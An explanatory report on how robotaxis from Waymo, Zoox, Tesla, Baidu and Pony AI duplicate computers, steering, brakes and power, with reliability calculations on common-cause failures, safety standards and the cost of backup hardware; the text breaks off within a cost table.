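In its 2020 safety report, Waymo described a secondary computer that was "always running in the background" and would bring the car to a safe stop if it detected that the primary one had failed. The passenger would then need another car to finish the trip. The design was fail-safe if the car stopped somewhere safe, but it wasn't fail-operational.

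Waymo gave a different description in August 2026. It compared its current computer to "two independent engines" that normally operate as one unit, and wrote that if one has a fault, "the other seamlessly takes over". It did not say that the remaining one would be used only to stop the car.

The newer design makes it more plausible that a car could finish its trip after a computer fault, because a unit that already does much of the driving may be able to continue, unlike a backup that can only stop the car. But Waymo doesn't say what the car does after the switch. It would have no spare computer left, so a second failure could leave it unable to plan even a stop. Waymo's comparison with engines suggests a sensible policy. When a twin-engine airliner loses an engine, its pilots divert to a suitable airport instead of continuing to a distant destination. A robotaxi could similarly finish a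 two-minute ride but cut short a 40-minute one.

Waymo also doesn't say whether one unit can run the full workload. It wrote that the two normally run "full parallel workloads", which could mean either that each runs a complete copy of the driving software or that they split the software between them. If each runs a complete copy, the remaining unit could still run all of it after a fault. If they split software that needs 140 percent of one unit's capacity, each would normally run at 70 percent, and after a fault the remaining unit would have to drop about 29 percent of the work. It could perhaps process fewer pictures per second or suspend less urgent tasks. These might include the vision-language model, a neural network that interprets both images and text, which according to ServeTheHome handles jobs that can tolerate more delay. The car would then be fail-degraded and might need to slow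 down.

The published computing figures don't resolve the question. Waymo wrote that its custom chips together perform more than 1,000 trillion operations per second. SiliconANGLE counts two of these chips, a number not in Waymo's post, while ServeTheHome gives 160 trillion for the neural-network section of one chip. Two such sections would provide 320 trillion, so either the car has more chips or the figures count different things. The car's computer also contains conventional processors in addition to the custom chips.

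Nobody has said how many cars have the new computer, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*, which cites a Bloomberg report that the chip is going into the Ojai, Waymo's newest model. Most of the fleet was still Jaguars in August, according to SiliconANGLE. An undated Waymo web page still gives the older account of a secondary computer that stops the car. The 2020 report was about Chrysler minivans, so neither description necessarily fits the Jaguars.

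The 2020 design also had independent collision-avoidance systems to guard against mistakes that a second computer would repeat. They scanned the road ahead and behind, and slowed or stopped the car if the main system missed something in its path. Zoox has a similar safeguard, which uses its own perception and algorithms to check each path that the main software plans, and intervenes if the path is unsafe. Such safeguards are among the few backups in these cars that could help when no part has broken, and they can be much simpler than a second driving system because they only need to detect a likely collision.

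### Steering

In an ordinary car, an electric motor helps the driver turn the front wheels. If it fails, the steering becomes heavy, but the driver can usually still steer because a metal shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. In a driverless car, the motor does all the steering, so a car with only one steering motor can't steer if that motor fails.

Designers can install two steering motors, or one motor with two separate sets of copper windings. To be fully independent, each set needs its own controller, position sensor and power supply. If one fails, the other may supply only half the usual torque. That is normally enough in moving traffic, but it might not be enough to maneuver into a tight parking space, because tires are hardest to turn when the car is standing still.

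A failed steering motor can also hold back the working one. If its windings short-circuit, any movement of the steering drives a current through them that resists the movement. The working motor then has to overcome this drag as well as turn the wheels. To prevent this, the controller needs switches that disconnect the damaged windings.

According to Waymo's 2020 report, its cars had a "redundant drive motor system" with independent controllers and separate power supplies, and either one could steer the car if the other failed. Waymo didn't specify whether this meant two motors or one motor with two sets of windings, or how much torque would remain after a failure. In the usual layout, both would push the same steering rack, the bar that turns the front wheels, so neither could steer if the rack jammed. Carmakers generally guard against that kind of failure by making the part strong rather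 than duplicating it.

Zoox's robotaxi, which can drive in either direction, has a more complete backup because it steers with both its front and back wheels. In its second safety report, Zoox (2021) wrote that if the steering at one end fails, the vehicle can still drive safely using the steering at the other end. This backup covers a jammed steering rack as well as a failed steering motor.

The vehicle would, however, need more room to turn. If the wheels at the two ends turn by an angle *δ* in opposite directions, and the distance between the front and rear wheels is *L*, the vehicle follows a circle with a radius of about *L*/(2 tan *δ*). With one end held straight, the radius doubles to *L*/tan *δ*. The vehicle could still follow an ordinary street but might not fit into a small pickup space. This assumes the failed wheels are pointing straight ahead. If they jammed at an angle, the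 working wheels could turn to match and the vehicle would travel diagonally. That might get it to the curb but wouldn't be a good way to complete a trip. Zoox doesn't describe what happens in that case.

### Brakes

The brake pedal in an ordinary car pushes fluid toward the wheels, usually through two separate circuits so that a leak in one leaves the other working. In most cars, a driver who presses hard enough can slow the car even if all its electronics have failed. A driverless car needs an electrical device to create the pressure, and a second one in case the first fails. In many recent cars, an electric brake booster normally creates the pressure, and the pump in the stability-control system can take over if the booster fails.

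Two fully independent braking paths would have separate pumps, controllers, power supplies and network connections, but would normally still share brake discs, pads and tires. The backup path should also be able to keep the wheels from locking, because a car with locked front wheels can't steer, even if its backup steering works.

In 2020, Waymo described a "full secondary braking system" that would start working immediately if the primary one failed. Either system could bring the car to a safe stop. Waymo did not claim that the car would continue its trip on the second system. That seems right, because a car whose second braking system also failed might have no good way to stop, whereas a car that lost both computers could still use its brakes.

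Zoox says its vehicle has two electronic brake controllers, each able to work alone, and a separately controlled electronic parking brake for emergencies. The parking brake is a useful third layer, but parking brakes are typically weaker than the main brakes. If it slowed the vehicle at 2 meters per second squared instead of 6, a stop from 45 miles per hour would take about 100 meters instead of 34.

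Zoox doesn't say whether its two controllers operate separate pumps. If they shared a pump and it jammed, the vehicle would have only the parking brake and whatever slowing its electric motors could provide.

### Power

Two steering motors on the same battery cable will both stop if the cable breaks. The second motor helps if the first one burns out, but not if they lose power. The same is true of a backup computer or brake pump that shares a power cable with the main one.

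A second battery doesn't protect against a short circuit if both batteries feed the same wiring. If a worn cable touches the car's metal body, for example, it draws a very large current, and the voltage can collapse throughout the network. Computers may restart after losing power for a few thousandths of a second, and a conventional fuse can take longer than that to melt. Engineers can divide the wiring into two halves, joined by an electronic switch that opens as soon as the current surges. The half with the short then loses power while the other keeps running.

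To control the car, each half then needs a computer, a steering motor or set of windings, and a braking system. The parts that still work after a failure must also be able to communicate. If the working computer can send messages only through a network box that has lost power, the working motor won't receive them.

Waymo's minivans had two independent power sources for each critical driving system, meant to keep the systems running after a single power failure or "circuit interruptions", which are breaks in a circuit. Waymo didn't explain in its report how the car would isolate a short, which is often harder to deal with because it can disrupt the parts around it. The minivans also sent duplicate copies of critical control messages over separate Controller Area Network buses, the shared wires that connect a car's control units. If one bus or connector failed, the car could still pull over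 safely.

Zoox discloses more about its power system. Its vehicle has two high-voltage batteries, one under the seats on each side, and two drive motors. Zoox wrote that either battery can power either motor. Axios reported in *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021) that the vehicle can run on one battery or one motor.

The cross-connection helps when one battery and one motor fail. There are six possible pairs of failures among the two batteries and two motors. If each battery could supply only its own motor, the vehicle could still move in two of those cases, when the failed battery and failed motor belonged together. With the cross-connection, it can move in four, and is stranded only if both batteries or both motors fail.

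When batteries are connected so they can share power, a short in one can affect the other. In Zoox's design, a faulty battery can disconnect itself from the rest of the system. This makes the disconnecting switch as important as the second battery, but Zoox doesn't describe what happens if the switch sticks. The second battery also doesn't protect against running out of charge, because the two normally work in parallel and drain together.

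### How far each fault lets the car go

Zoox wrote that its vehicle has "no loss in vehicle function" after losing one high-voltage battery. It can finish its trip, or plan another route and then return to base for repairs. This is one of the clearest public descriptions of a robotaxi that is fail-operational in the strict sense, at least for that fault. However, the vehicle would presumably have about half its remaining range, so it could finish the trip only if it had enough charge left.

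If both high-voltage batteries in a Zoox vehicle fail, or both of the converters that supply low-voltage power, two 12-volt battery packs are meant to let the vehicle pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open its doors. EVMagz reports that losing a single battery is enough to make the vehicle pull over, but it seems to confuse that case with the loss of both. Zoox's own report is the better source.

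A vehicle that loses both main batteries may be able to pull over only if it is already moving. The 12-volt packs can run the steering and brakes, but they probably can't drive the wheels. At 25 miles per hour, the vehicle could coast a few hundred meters on level ground, far enough to reach the curb. If it was stopped at a red light, it would probably stay in its lane. If only the converters had failed, the main batteries might still be able to turn the motors.

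The two companies' most detailed published descriptions compare as follows. "Not stated" means that the company names the backup but doesn't say whether the trip continues.

| What fails | Waymo, 2020 design | Zoox, 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer or motion controller | Second computer stops the car safely | Backup unit can coordinate steering and speed; outcome not stated |
| One steering system | Other motor system steers; outcome not stated | Other end steers and the vehicle can still drive |
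| One braking system or controller | Other system can bring the car to a safe stop | Other controller works alone; outcome not stated |
| One main power source | Critical systems stay on; outcome not stated | Vehicle finishes its trip or returns to base |
| One control network | Car pulls over | Not described |

Zoox calls its two controllers the Executive Motion Unit and the Backup Motion Unit. They run on separate power systems and constantly monitor each other, and each can coordinate all the steering and speed functions. A unit that can do this may not be able to recognize a pedestrian or plan a route, so it might bring the vehicle to a controlled stop after the main driving computer failed but be unable to take the passenger any farther. A brochure from Zoox (2025) mentions a powerful main computer and "redundant backups" that hold the company's software, but it doesn't specify whether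 a backup can do everything the main computer does.

Zoox has also avoided promising that its vehicle can always keep driving after a failure. In 2021 it said it aspired to be fail-operational "as much as possible", and that the vehicle might respond to a major failure by continuing with limited abilities, driving to a suitable stopping place or making a quick emergency stop. In its 2026 safety framework, Zoox wrote that redundant hardware ensures "a level of functionality" after a fault, and that its fault strategies take account of both safety and completing the mission. It published no thresholds for choosing between them.

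### What regulatory filings add

Regulatory filings could fill some of these gaps, because they can contain more technical detail than a brochure. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA doesn't approve each model before sale. Manufacturers don't have to send NHTSA evidence of compliance when they certify a vehicle, as Zoox (2022) pointed out in a letter to the agency. Axios reports that there are no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough.

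NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain how it had certified a vehicle without conventional controls. Zoox replied in a letter that it had designed redundancy into the vehicle so that the vehicle would "continue to operate safely even if certain systems become unavailable". Most of the letter's detailed technical answers are blacked out in the public copy.

In August 2025 Zoox applied for an exemption from parts of eight safety standards, including the one for brakes. Its vehicle has no brake pedal because Zoox designed it never to have a human driver. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the company supplied nine appendices and then answered further questions about the vehicle's design, driving system and operations. Zoox asked to keep parts of this material confidential, so the public docket contains redacted versions.

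NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years on July 31. The basis Zoox had chosen for its request required the agency to accept that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The agency also kept some control over how Zoox uses the vehicles through operating authorizations, which it can expand as the technology matures. The decision suggests that a regulator with access to more information found the design acceptable overall, but it doesn't show how quickly the backup brakes respond or how hard they can brake.

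Zoox describes how it analyzes hardware faults but doesn't list the figures for individual parts. Its engineers estimate how often faults will occur and what share the vehicle's own checks will detect. They then check whether any single fault could get past both the backups and the monitors. The company uses the results in its overall risk assessment.

### Tesla, Baidu and Pony AI

Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* describes the Cybercab as a two-seat Level 4 vehicle that typically has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger couldn't take over if the computer or brakes failed. The guide also warns rescue crews that low-voltage power may be unavailable after a collision. Cars generally use low-voltage power to run their computers and their steering and brake controllers, so a Cybercab that lost all of it in a crash might be unable to move out of traffic unless a separate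 supply kept those parts running. The warning doesn't establish whether the car has one.

At an event for investors in 2019, Tesla engineers showed a computer with two identical chips on separate power supplies, and Elon Musk said the car could keep driving if one chip failed. Tesla was putting that computer into cars with a human driver, so the presentation isn't evidence of what the Cybercab does after a fault. That would depend on whether one chip could run all the software, as with Waymo's newer computer.

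Unlike Zoox, Tesla put its vehicle on the road without an exemption, by certifying that it meets all the federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification after Tesla began commercial service with driverless Cybercabs in Austin. Certification creates less of a public record than an exemption, which requires an application, a public comment period and a written decision. The investigation may produce more documents, but it concerns compliance with the existing standards, which a car could meet even if it couldn't finish a trip after one of its computers fails.

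Baidu's 2022 launch announcement for its Apollo RT6 robotaxi listed two computing units and redundancy in both the vehicle and the driving system. That puts it in the same broad category as Waymo and Zoox, but a list of duplicated parts doesn't show whether the second computer finishes the trip or only stops the car. What Pony AI's backups can do may vary by model, because its three newest robotaxis use base cars from Toyota and the Chinese carmakers BAIC and GAC, and much of the steering, braking and power equipment normally comes with the base car. A backup braking system in one model would not show that the other two have an equally capable one.

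## What reliability calculations say duplication achieves

Developers rarely publish how often their computers, motors and sensors fail, but a short calculation can show roughly how much a second copy improves reliability and what could undo that improvement. The numbers in the worked example are illustrative, not measurements of any company's cars.

### How often both computers fail

Suppose a car has two computers, either of which can drive it alone, and each fails at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour. Either may fail first, so the car loses one of them at a rate of 2*λ*. It must then keep driving for a time *τ* before it can stop somewhere safe. The chance that the other computer fails during that time is about *λτ*, provided this is a small number. The car therefore loses both at a rate of

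*r* = 2*λ* × *λτ* = 2*λ*²*τ*

Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, assume that a car's computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours. At that rate, a car with two computers that needs two minutes to reach the shoulder after one fails would lose both about once in 1.5 billion hours. A car with one computer would lose it 150,000 times as often.

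At these rates, a fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would cover about 88 million hours and have 8,800 computer failures a year if each car had one computer. With two computers in each car, the fleet would have a double failure about once in 17 years. Even then, the car might avoid a crash if its steering and brake controllers followed a stored path to a stop.

The result is proportional to *τ*, the time the car keeps driving after the first failure. A car that drives for 20 minutes to finish its trip is ten times as likely to lose its second computer as one that stops in two minutes. If the car stayed in service for 12 hours, the risk would be 360 times that of stopping in two minutes, so the operator should repair the car before its next trip.

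Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, argues that cars need to tolerate only single faults because they can usually reach a safe state more quickly and easily than airplanes can. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) describes how a car can abandon its trip to stay safe, since stopping usually takes much less time than the trip would have.

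If any one of three computers can drive the car, the calculated rate of losing all three is 3*λ*³*τ*², or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour. That is 200,000 times lower than for a pair, but only if the failures are independent.

### When one cause disables both

In a common-cause failure, the second computer fails for the same reason as the first. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, defines such a failure by this shared cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes both parts to the cause. If a software bug crashes two computers, for example, the coupling factor is that both run the same software. One cause can also affect many cars at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco affected Waymo's fleet in December 2025.

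The simplest way to include common causes is the beta-factor model. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explain that it splits a part's failure rate into an independent portion and a shared portion. If *β* is the shared fraction, the car loses both computers at a rate of

*r* = 2(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*τ* + *βλ*

Suppose 1 percent of failures hit both computers. The rate of independent double failures barely changes, but shared failures add 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 1,500 times as much. The fleet of 20,000 cars would then have about 88 double failures a year instead of one every 17 years. The second computer is still well worth having, since it makes failures that leave the car without a computer 100 times rarer, though they would be 150,000 times rarer if all failures were independent.

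Common causes would have to account for fewer than one failure in 150,000 to produce no more double failures than coincidence does. Nobody could confirm such a small share before launch. Even if the share were 1 percent, a test fleet of 100 cars driving 12 hours a day would see a double failure only about once in two years. Werling and colleagues point out that the beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause, is hard to estimate because failures are rare.

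In the basic model, the shared term stays the same however many identical copies the car carries. A third computer would therefore prevent about one double failure in 17 years, while halving *β* would prevent 44 every year. Engineers could halve *β* by giving the two computers separate power and cooling, or different software. In practice, though, some common causes would disable only two computers out of three, and a third copy would help in those cases.

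### Faults that the checks miss

The calculation so far also assumes that the car detects every failure. If its checks miss a fault in the main computer, the backup never takes over, even if it is working. Diagnostic coverage, *c*, is the share of faults that the checks detect, so undetected faults occur at a rate of (1 − *c*)*λ*. With 99 percent coverage, that is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same as the common-cause term.

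An idle backup can also develop a hidden fault. If the operator tests it every *T* driving hours, an average of *T*/2 hours have passed since the last test at any given moment, so the chance that the backup is dead is about *λT*/2. The main computer therefore fails while the backup is dead at a rate of about *λ*²*T*/2. The table compares these risks for the same fleet, assuming 12 driving hours between daily tests and 360 between monthly ones.

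| How the car loses its ability to drive | Formula | Rate per hour | Events per year in 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only computer fails | *λ* | 10⁻⁴ | 8,800 |
| Both fail independently within 2 minutes | 2*λ*²*τ* | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.06 |
| Both fail independently within 20 minutes | 2*λ*²*τ* | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 |
| Backup is already dead, with daily tests | *λ*²*T*/2 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 |
| Backup is already dead, with monthly tests | *λ*²*T*/2 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 160 |
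| One cause disables both (1 percent of failures) | *βλ* | 10⁻⁶ | 88 |
| Checks miss the main computer's fault (1 percent) | (1 − *c*)*λ* | 10⁻⁶ | 88 |

Frequent testing is a cheap remedy for hidden faults, but it works less well against common causes. exida, a safety consultancy, gives a formula for a pair of units that both sit idle until something goes wrong, such as two emergency braking units. The chance that neither works when needed is approximately

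*P* = (*λ*ᵢ*T*)²/3 + *λ*꜀*T*/2

where *λ*ᵢ is the independent failure rate and *λ*꜀ the shared one. Switching from monthly to daily tests makes *T* 30 times smaller. That reduces the independent term 900-fold but the shared term only 30-fold, so common causes account for most of the remaining risk.

This problem also occurs in computer systems outside cars. *Hybrid reliability modeling of fault-tolerant computer systems* explains that a system with enough spares seldom fails by running out of them. The main danger is that it will fail to detect a fault, isolate the bad part or reconfigure the rest.

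A third computer can help detect faults by allowing a majority vote, but requiring two working computers makes the system more likely to fail than if one were enough. Julitz and colleagues found that designs in which any one computer is enough survive longest, but rejected them because such designs can't diagnose themselves. Among their designs with three computers and three sensors, they preferred two-out-of-three voting for both, even though that design was less likely to survive an average service life than a single computer and sensor.

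This odd result comes from leaving out repairs. Three computers have more chances to fail than one, and the vote no longer works after two failures. After about 6,900 hours, counting only the computers, the voting design is less likely than a single computer to still be working. If the operator repairs the car after the first failure, however, the rate of losing the vote is only 6*λ*²*τ*, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A third computer is then a reasonable purchase if it catches wrong answers that the pair would miss.

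### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, gives safety requirements an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers set the level by considering how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how easily the driver or other road users could avoid the harm. A robotaxi has no driver to avoid the harm, which tends to push its requirements toward D.

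At level D, the target for random hardware failures that violate a safety requirement is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or fewer than one per 100 million hours. The pair of computers in the example easily meets the target if they fail independently, but misses it by a factor of 100 if 1 percent of failures are shared. To meet the target, engineers could reduce the shared fraction to one in 10,000, or keep it at 1 percent and use computers that each fail only once in a million hours. The comparison is rough because the example counts every failure that stops a computer, while the standard's target covers only random hardware failures that violate a safety requirement.

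For level D, the standard also sets diagnostic coverage targets of roughly 99 percent for faults that could be dangerous alone and 90 percent for those that could stay hidden until another fault occurs. Schorn suggests an even stricter overall goal than 10⁻⁸. He argues that cars should at least match the aerospace requirement of a billion hours between failures, since people spend more time in cars than in aircraft.

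Neither figure includes software bugs. Werling and colleagues note that engineers have no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so standards prescribe careful development methods instead. Two computers could therefore meet the hardware target and still fail together because of the same software bug.

ISO 26262 lets developers split a strict requirement between redundant parts, a process called decomposition. For example, two level B steering controllers can together meet a level D requirement to keep the car in its lane. The controllers must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement alone. Decomposition can make each controller easier to develop, but it doesn't relax the hardware target for the whole system. The standard gives little help with choosing an arrangement of parts, according to *Methodology to Model, Evaluate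 and Decompose Safety Architectures* (2024).

Decomposition works poorly for perception. No camera or lidar can detect every pedestrian in time, so neither sensor meets the requirement alone. Werling and colleagues conclude that developers must build each sensor channel to the original integrity level, even if voting among the channels would catch most mistakes. They propose changing the standard so that developers could justify decomposition with a numerical analysis of how software faults and perception errors combine.

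### What a safety case adds

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence.

A developer might claim that losing the main computer doesn't put anyone at unreasonable risk. To support this, it would have to argue that the car detects the failure, that the backup can bring the car to a safe stopping place, and that no single cause is likely to disable both computers. The evidence could include tests that cut the power to one computer, an analysis of the wiring, and records from the fleet.

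UL 4600 calls for developers to keep measuring whether the claims in their safety case hold on the road, so they can correct bad assumptions after launch. If a developer had assumed that 1 percent of computer failures were shared and its fleet data showed 3 percent, it would have to revisit the argument. An independent assessor also reviews the case. But the standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or specify how many backups a car needs, so the quality of a safety case depends heavily on its evidence.

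ISO 26262 is narrower because it assumes the car's specified behavior is safe. Werling and colleagues point out, for example, that if the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, an ISO 26262 analysis won't treat hitting a pothole at full speed as a malfunction. ISO 21448 deals with such gaps, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to turn a risk limit for the whole car into a performance target for one sensor. None of these standards requires a robotaxi to finish its trip after a fault, so a car that always stops safely could satisfy all three.

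### Four designs compared

The two-computer formula leaves out the monitors and voters that decide which computer to trust. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models these too, and compares four designs for a Level 4 car on a highway. The team is from the University of Florence and the automotive supplier TTTech Auto.

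- **Triple modular redundancy** has three complete driving systems with different software. Two simple voters, one a backup for the other, look for a majority among their outputs.
- **Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback** has a main system, a fallback that can bring the car to a stop, and a single monitor that checks both.
- **Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback** gives the main system and the fallback a checker each.
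- **AD-EYE** has a supervisor that sets limits on what the main system may do. If the main system exceeds them, a fallback takes over, but nothing checks the fallback's output.

All four also have a stored emergency maneuver, such as braking to a stop, for when no system can be trusted to drive.

The researchers used stochastic activity networks, diagrams in which tokens stand for working parts and randomly timed events remove them. Software calculates from these how likely the car is to be working, safely stopped or in an unsafe state. They set the failure rate at 10⁻⁵ per hour for complex parts, such as driving systems and monitors, and 10⁻⁶ per hour for the simple voters and selectors. In the baseline, 87.5 percent of the complex parts' failures were independent and the rest affected two or more parts at once. They assumed that a failed part gave wrong outputs 30 percent of the time and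 otherwise produced no output, and that the stored maneuver succeeded 85 percent of the time.

Three working systems can also disagree because each may choose a slightly different path. The researchers tried rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ disagreements per hour, labelled rare, occasional and frequent below. The table ranks the designs over periods of up to 35,000 hours, with 1 as the best.

| Design | Avoiding an unsafe state | Staying in operation |
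|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | 1 | 3 |
| Channel-wise | 2 | 5 |
| Triple, rare disagreement | 3 (ahead of channel-wise early on) | 1–2 |
| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 |
| Triple, occasional disagreement | 5 | 1–2 |
| Triple, frequent disagreement | 6 | 6 |

The triple design was the best at staying in operation if its systems seldom disagreed, but the worst at both tasks if they disagreed often, because each failed vote triggered the stored maneuver, which could also go wrong. A third driving system can therefore make a car less safe if the vote is badly designed.

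Drago and colleagues also ran the model until every car had stopped or become unsafe. AD-EYE and the channel-wise design were the most likely to end safely, because they tend to stop at the first failure. The triple design with rare disagreement and the layer-wise design ended unsafely more often, because they kept driving while further faults accumulated.

In sensitivity tests that varied one assumption at a time, raising the chance that the stored maneuver succeeds from 75 to 95 percent made safe endings more likely, especially for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which use it most. In the channel-wise design, a monitor that stops sending output is enough to trigger the maneuver. With the baseline inputs, this failure alone makes the car unsafe about 9 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A better emergency stop or a second monitor might therefore improve safety more than another driving system would.

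Increasing the share of failures that produce wrong outputs from 10 to 50 percent led to more unsafe endings, most noticeably in the layer-wise design. It had little effect on how AD-EYE and the channel-wise design ended, but it lengthened their average time in operation, partly because a silent failure could trigger an immediate stop while a wrong output could lead to a slower, controlled one. A longer time in operation is not necessarily a good sign, because with AD-EYE the car also kept driving when some wrong outputs from the fallback went unnoticed.

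The result for common-cause failures seems to contradict the two-computer example. The researchers raised the share of independent failures to 95 percent and lowered it to 80 or 85 percent (the paper gives both figures). The balance of safe and unsafe endings hardly changed. The cars stayed in operation longer when more failures were shared, because one shared event replaces several separate ones and the first failure therefore tends to come later.

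The difference arises mainly because the model doesn't include repairs, so independent failures can accumulate over thousands of hours. Even one failure can trigger the stored maneuver, which is unreliable. In a robotaxi that stops within two minutes and then goes to a workshop, independent failures have almost no time to coincide. At the study's baseline rates, two computers in such a robotaxi would fail from a shared cause nearly 200,000 times as often as by coincidence. The study is therefore not good evidence that robotaxi developers can neglect common causes.

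Drago and colleagues also left out the time it takes to detect a fault and the option of driving on with reduced abilities. They took their inputs from preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, and didn't check the results against real cars. They present the rankings as a guide to trade-offs rather than a prediction of failure rates. The rankings could differ for city driving, since stopping on a quiet street is usually easier than stopping on a highway.

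### Perception errors are not random failures

These formulas suit parts that break at a fairly steady rate, whatever is on the road. Errors in learned perception depend on the scene. A neural network that misses a pedestrian carrying a large mirror will probably make the same mistake if the scene appears again, whether in that car or in any other running the same software.

Engineers can model such errors by estimating the chance of a mistake per encounter or per hour, but they need a great deal of data. Werling and colleagues estimate an hourly rate as (*n* + 1)/*t*, where *n* is the number of failures observed in *t* hours. In their example, 2,000 hours without a lane-keeping failure give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. By the same formula, reaching 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 100 million hours without a failure, and a major software update could make much of that evidence outdated.

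As with Mobileye's two channels, developers can reduce testing by measuring each sensor's error rate separately and multiplying the rates, but only if the errors are independent. Some scenes are hard for every sensor. If two sensors miss pedestrians only in the hardest 1 percent of scenes, both will miss the same pedestrian 100 times as often as multiplication predicts, even if their errors are independent within those scenes.

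*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) compares a binomial model, which treats sensor errors as independent, with a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence. It warns that dependencies and shared failure modes may invalidate any reduction in testing.

Measurements suggest that camera and lidar misses are not independent. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 objects in a public driving dataset. The camera detector missed 53.6 percent of them and the lidar detector 39.8 percent. If the misses were independent, 21.3 percent of the objects would have gone undetected by both, but 31.2 percent did. Distant objects explain part of the gap because they are hard for both sensors to detect. Even within 10 meters, however,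 5.2 percent went undetected by both, compared with the 2.9 percent expected if the misses were independent.

These miss rates are much too high to represent a robotaxi. Cao and colleagues tested research detectors frame by frame, whereas a robotaxi has many chances to detect an object as it approaches and also has radar. The comparison still shows that two very different sensors can have trouble with the same objects.

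It also shows that the value of a backup depends on what it has to detect. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8 percent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 percent of trucks, so losing the camera would matter more for cones. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly recommends that engineers judge redundancy by the abilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

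Some faults also undermine several sensors without breaking any of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that assuming sensors fail independently is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but radar keeps working. That assumption can be wrong when software delays the data before the car combines them, or when poor calibration puts objects in the wrong place.

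A more realistic model must include the causes of failure that sensors share. Werling and colleagues do this with Bayesian networks, which represent how one condition affects the probability of others. Rain, for example, can shorten the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthen its braking distance. They simulate many versions of a dangerous scene, such as a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane. In their illustrative example, the estimated rate of serious injuries was about seven times the limit for all scenes combined. They solved this without adding a sensor, by limiting how much faster the car could drive than traffic in the neighboring lanes.

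*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models errors in both perception and driving decisions. In one set of experiments, the chance that the driving software mishandled a hazard it had detected correctly and in time ranged from one in a million to one in 100,000. This chance dominated the overall risk, and the other parameters varied in those experiments had a negligible effect. With inputs like these, a spare sensor would add little safety, and developers would do better to improve the driving decisions or add an independent check on them.

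## What backup hardware costs and which parts can be removed

A spare sensor or computer costs money even if it never takes over. The developer must buy it, power it and test how the car drives without it, and the operator must repair it when it breaks. Most public prices are for complete cars or driving systems, so they give only a rough idea of what one backup costs.

### The costs that follow the purchase

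Some parts are now cheap to buy. Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, took in RMB 978 million from about 729,700 lidars in the third quarter of 2026, according to 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. That averages about RMB 1,340, or $200, per lidar. Most went into ordinary cars with driver assistance, and a long-range lidar for a robotaxi probably costs more.

Backup hardware can also add significant running costs. If a backup computer and its cooling draw 500 watts, they use 6 kilowatt-hours over a 12-hour day, which costs about $330 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An electric car that uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile would also lose 20 miles of driving a day. The computer needs its own power and network cables, and backup cameras and lidars need calibration when new and after a repair or hard knock.

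Testing may cost more than any of the backup hardware. A car with 40 sensors, like Waymo's fifth generation, can lose one sensor in 40 ways and two in 780. With the sixth generation's 23 sensors, there are 23 ways to lose one and 253 ways to lose two. Engineers don't have to test every pair, but they need a good reason for each one they skip, and a major software update may require them to repeat some of the work.

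A broken backup part can also take an otherwise working car off the road. In Shenzhen in February 2026, Pony AI's newest robotaxis each averaged RMB 338 a day in net revenue, according to *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*. At that rate, a car that waits four days for a repair loses about as much revenue as an average Hesai lidar costs.

Cheaper insurance could offset some of the cost of backups. Pony AI reported that premiums for its newest cars fell 19 percent at renewal, to about 40 percent of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. The company credits its safety record but doesn't say how much its backups contributed to it.

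### Disclosed prices and outside estimates

Pony AI aims for its 2027 robotaxi to cost less than RMB 230,000, including the base vehicle, battery and driving system, according to *Pony.ai at Auto China 2026* (2026). Baidu's sixth-generation robotaxi, launched in 2022, cost RMB 250,000 to manufacture, according to TechNode (2025). The Waymo and Tesla figures below are mostly Morgan Stanley estimates, which appear in Molla's *What Waymo’s new van means for Tesla* and The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*.

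| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pony AI complete car, 2027 model | Under $33,000 | Company target |
| Baidu complete car, 2022 model | $34,300 | Press report of manufacturing cost |
| Tesla robotaxi, complete car | $36,000 | Morgan Stanley estimate |
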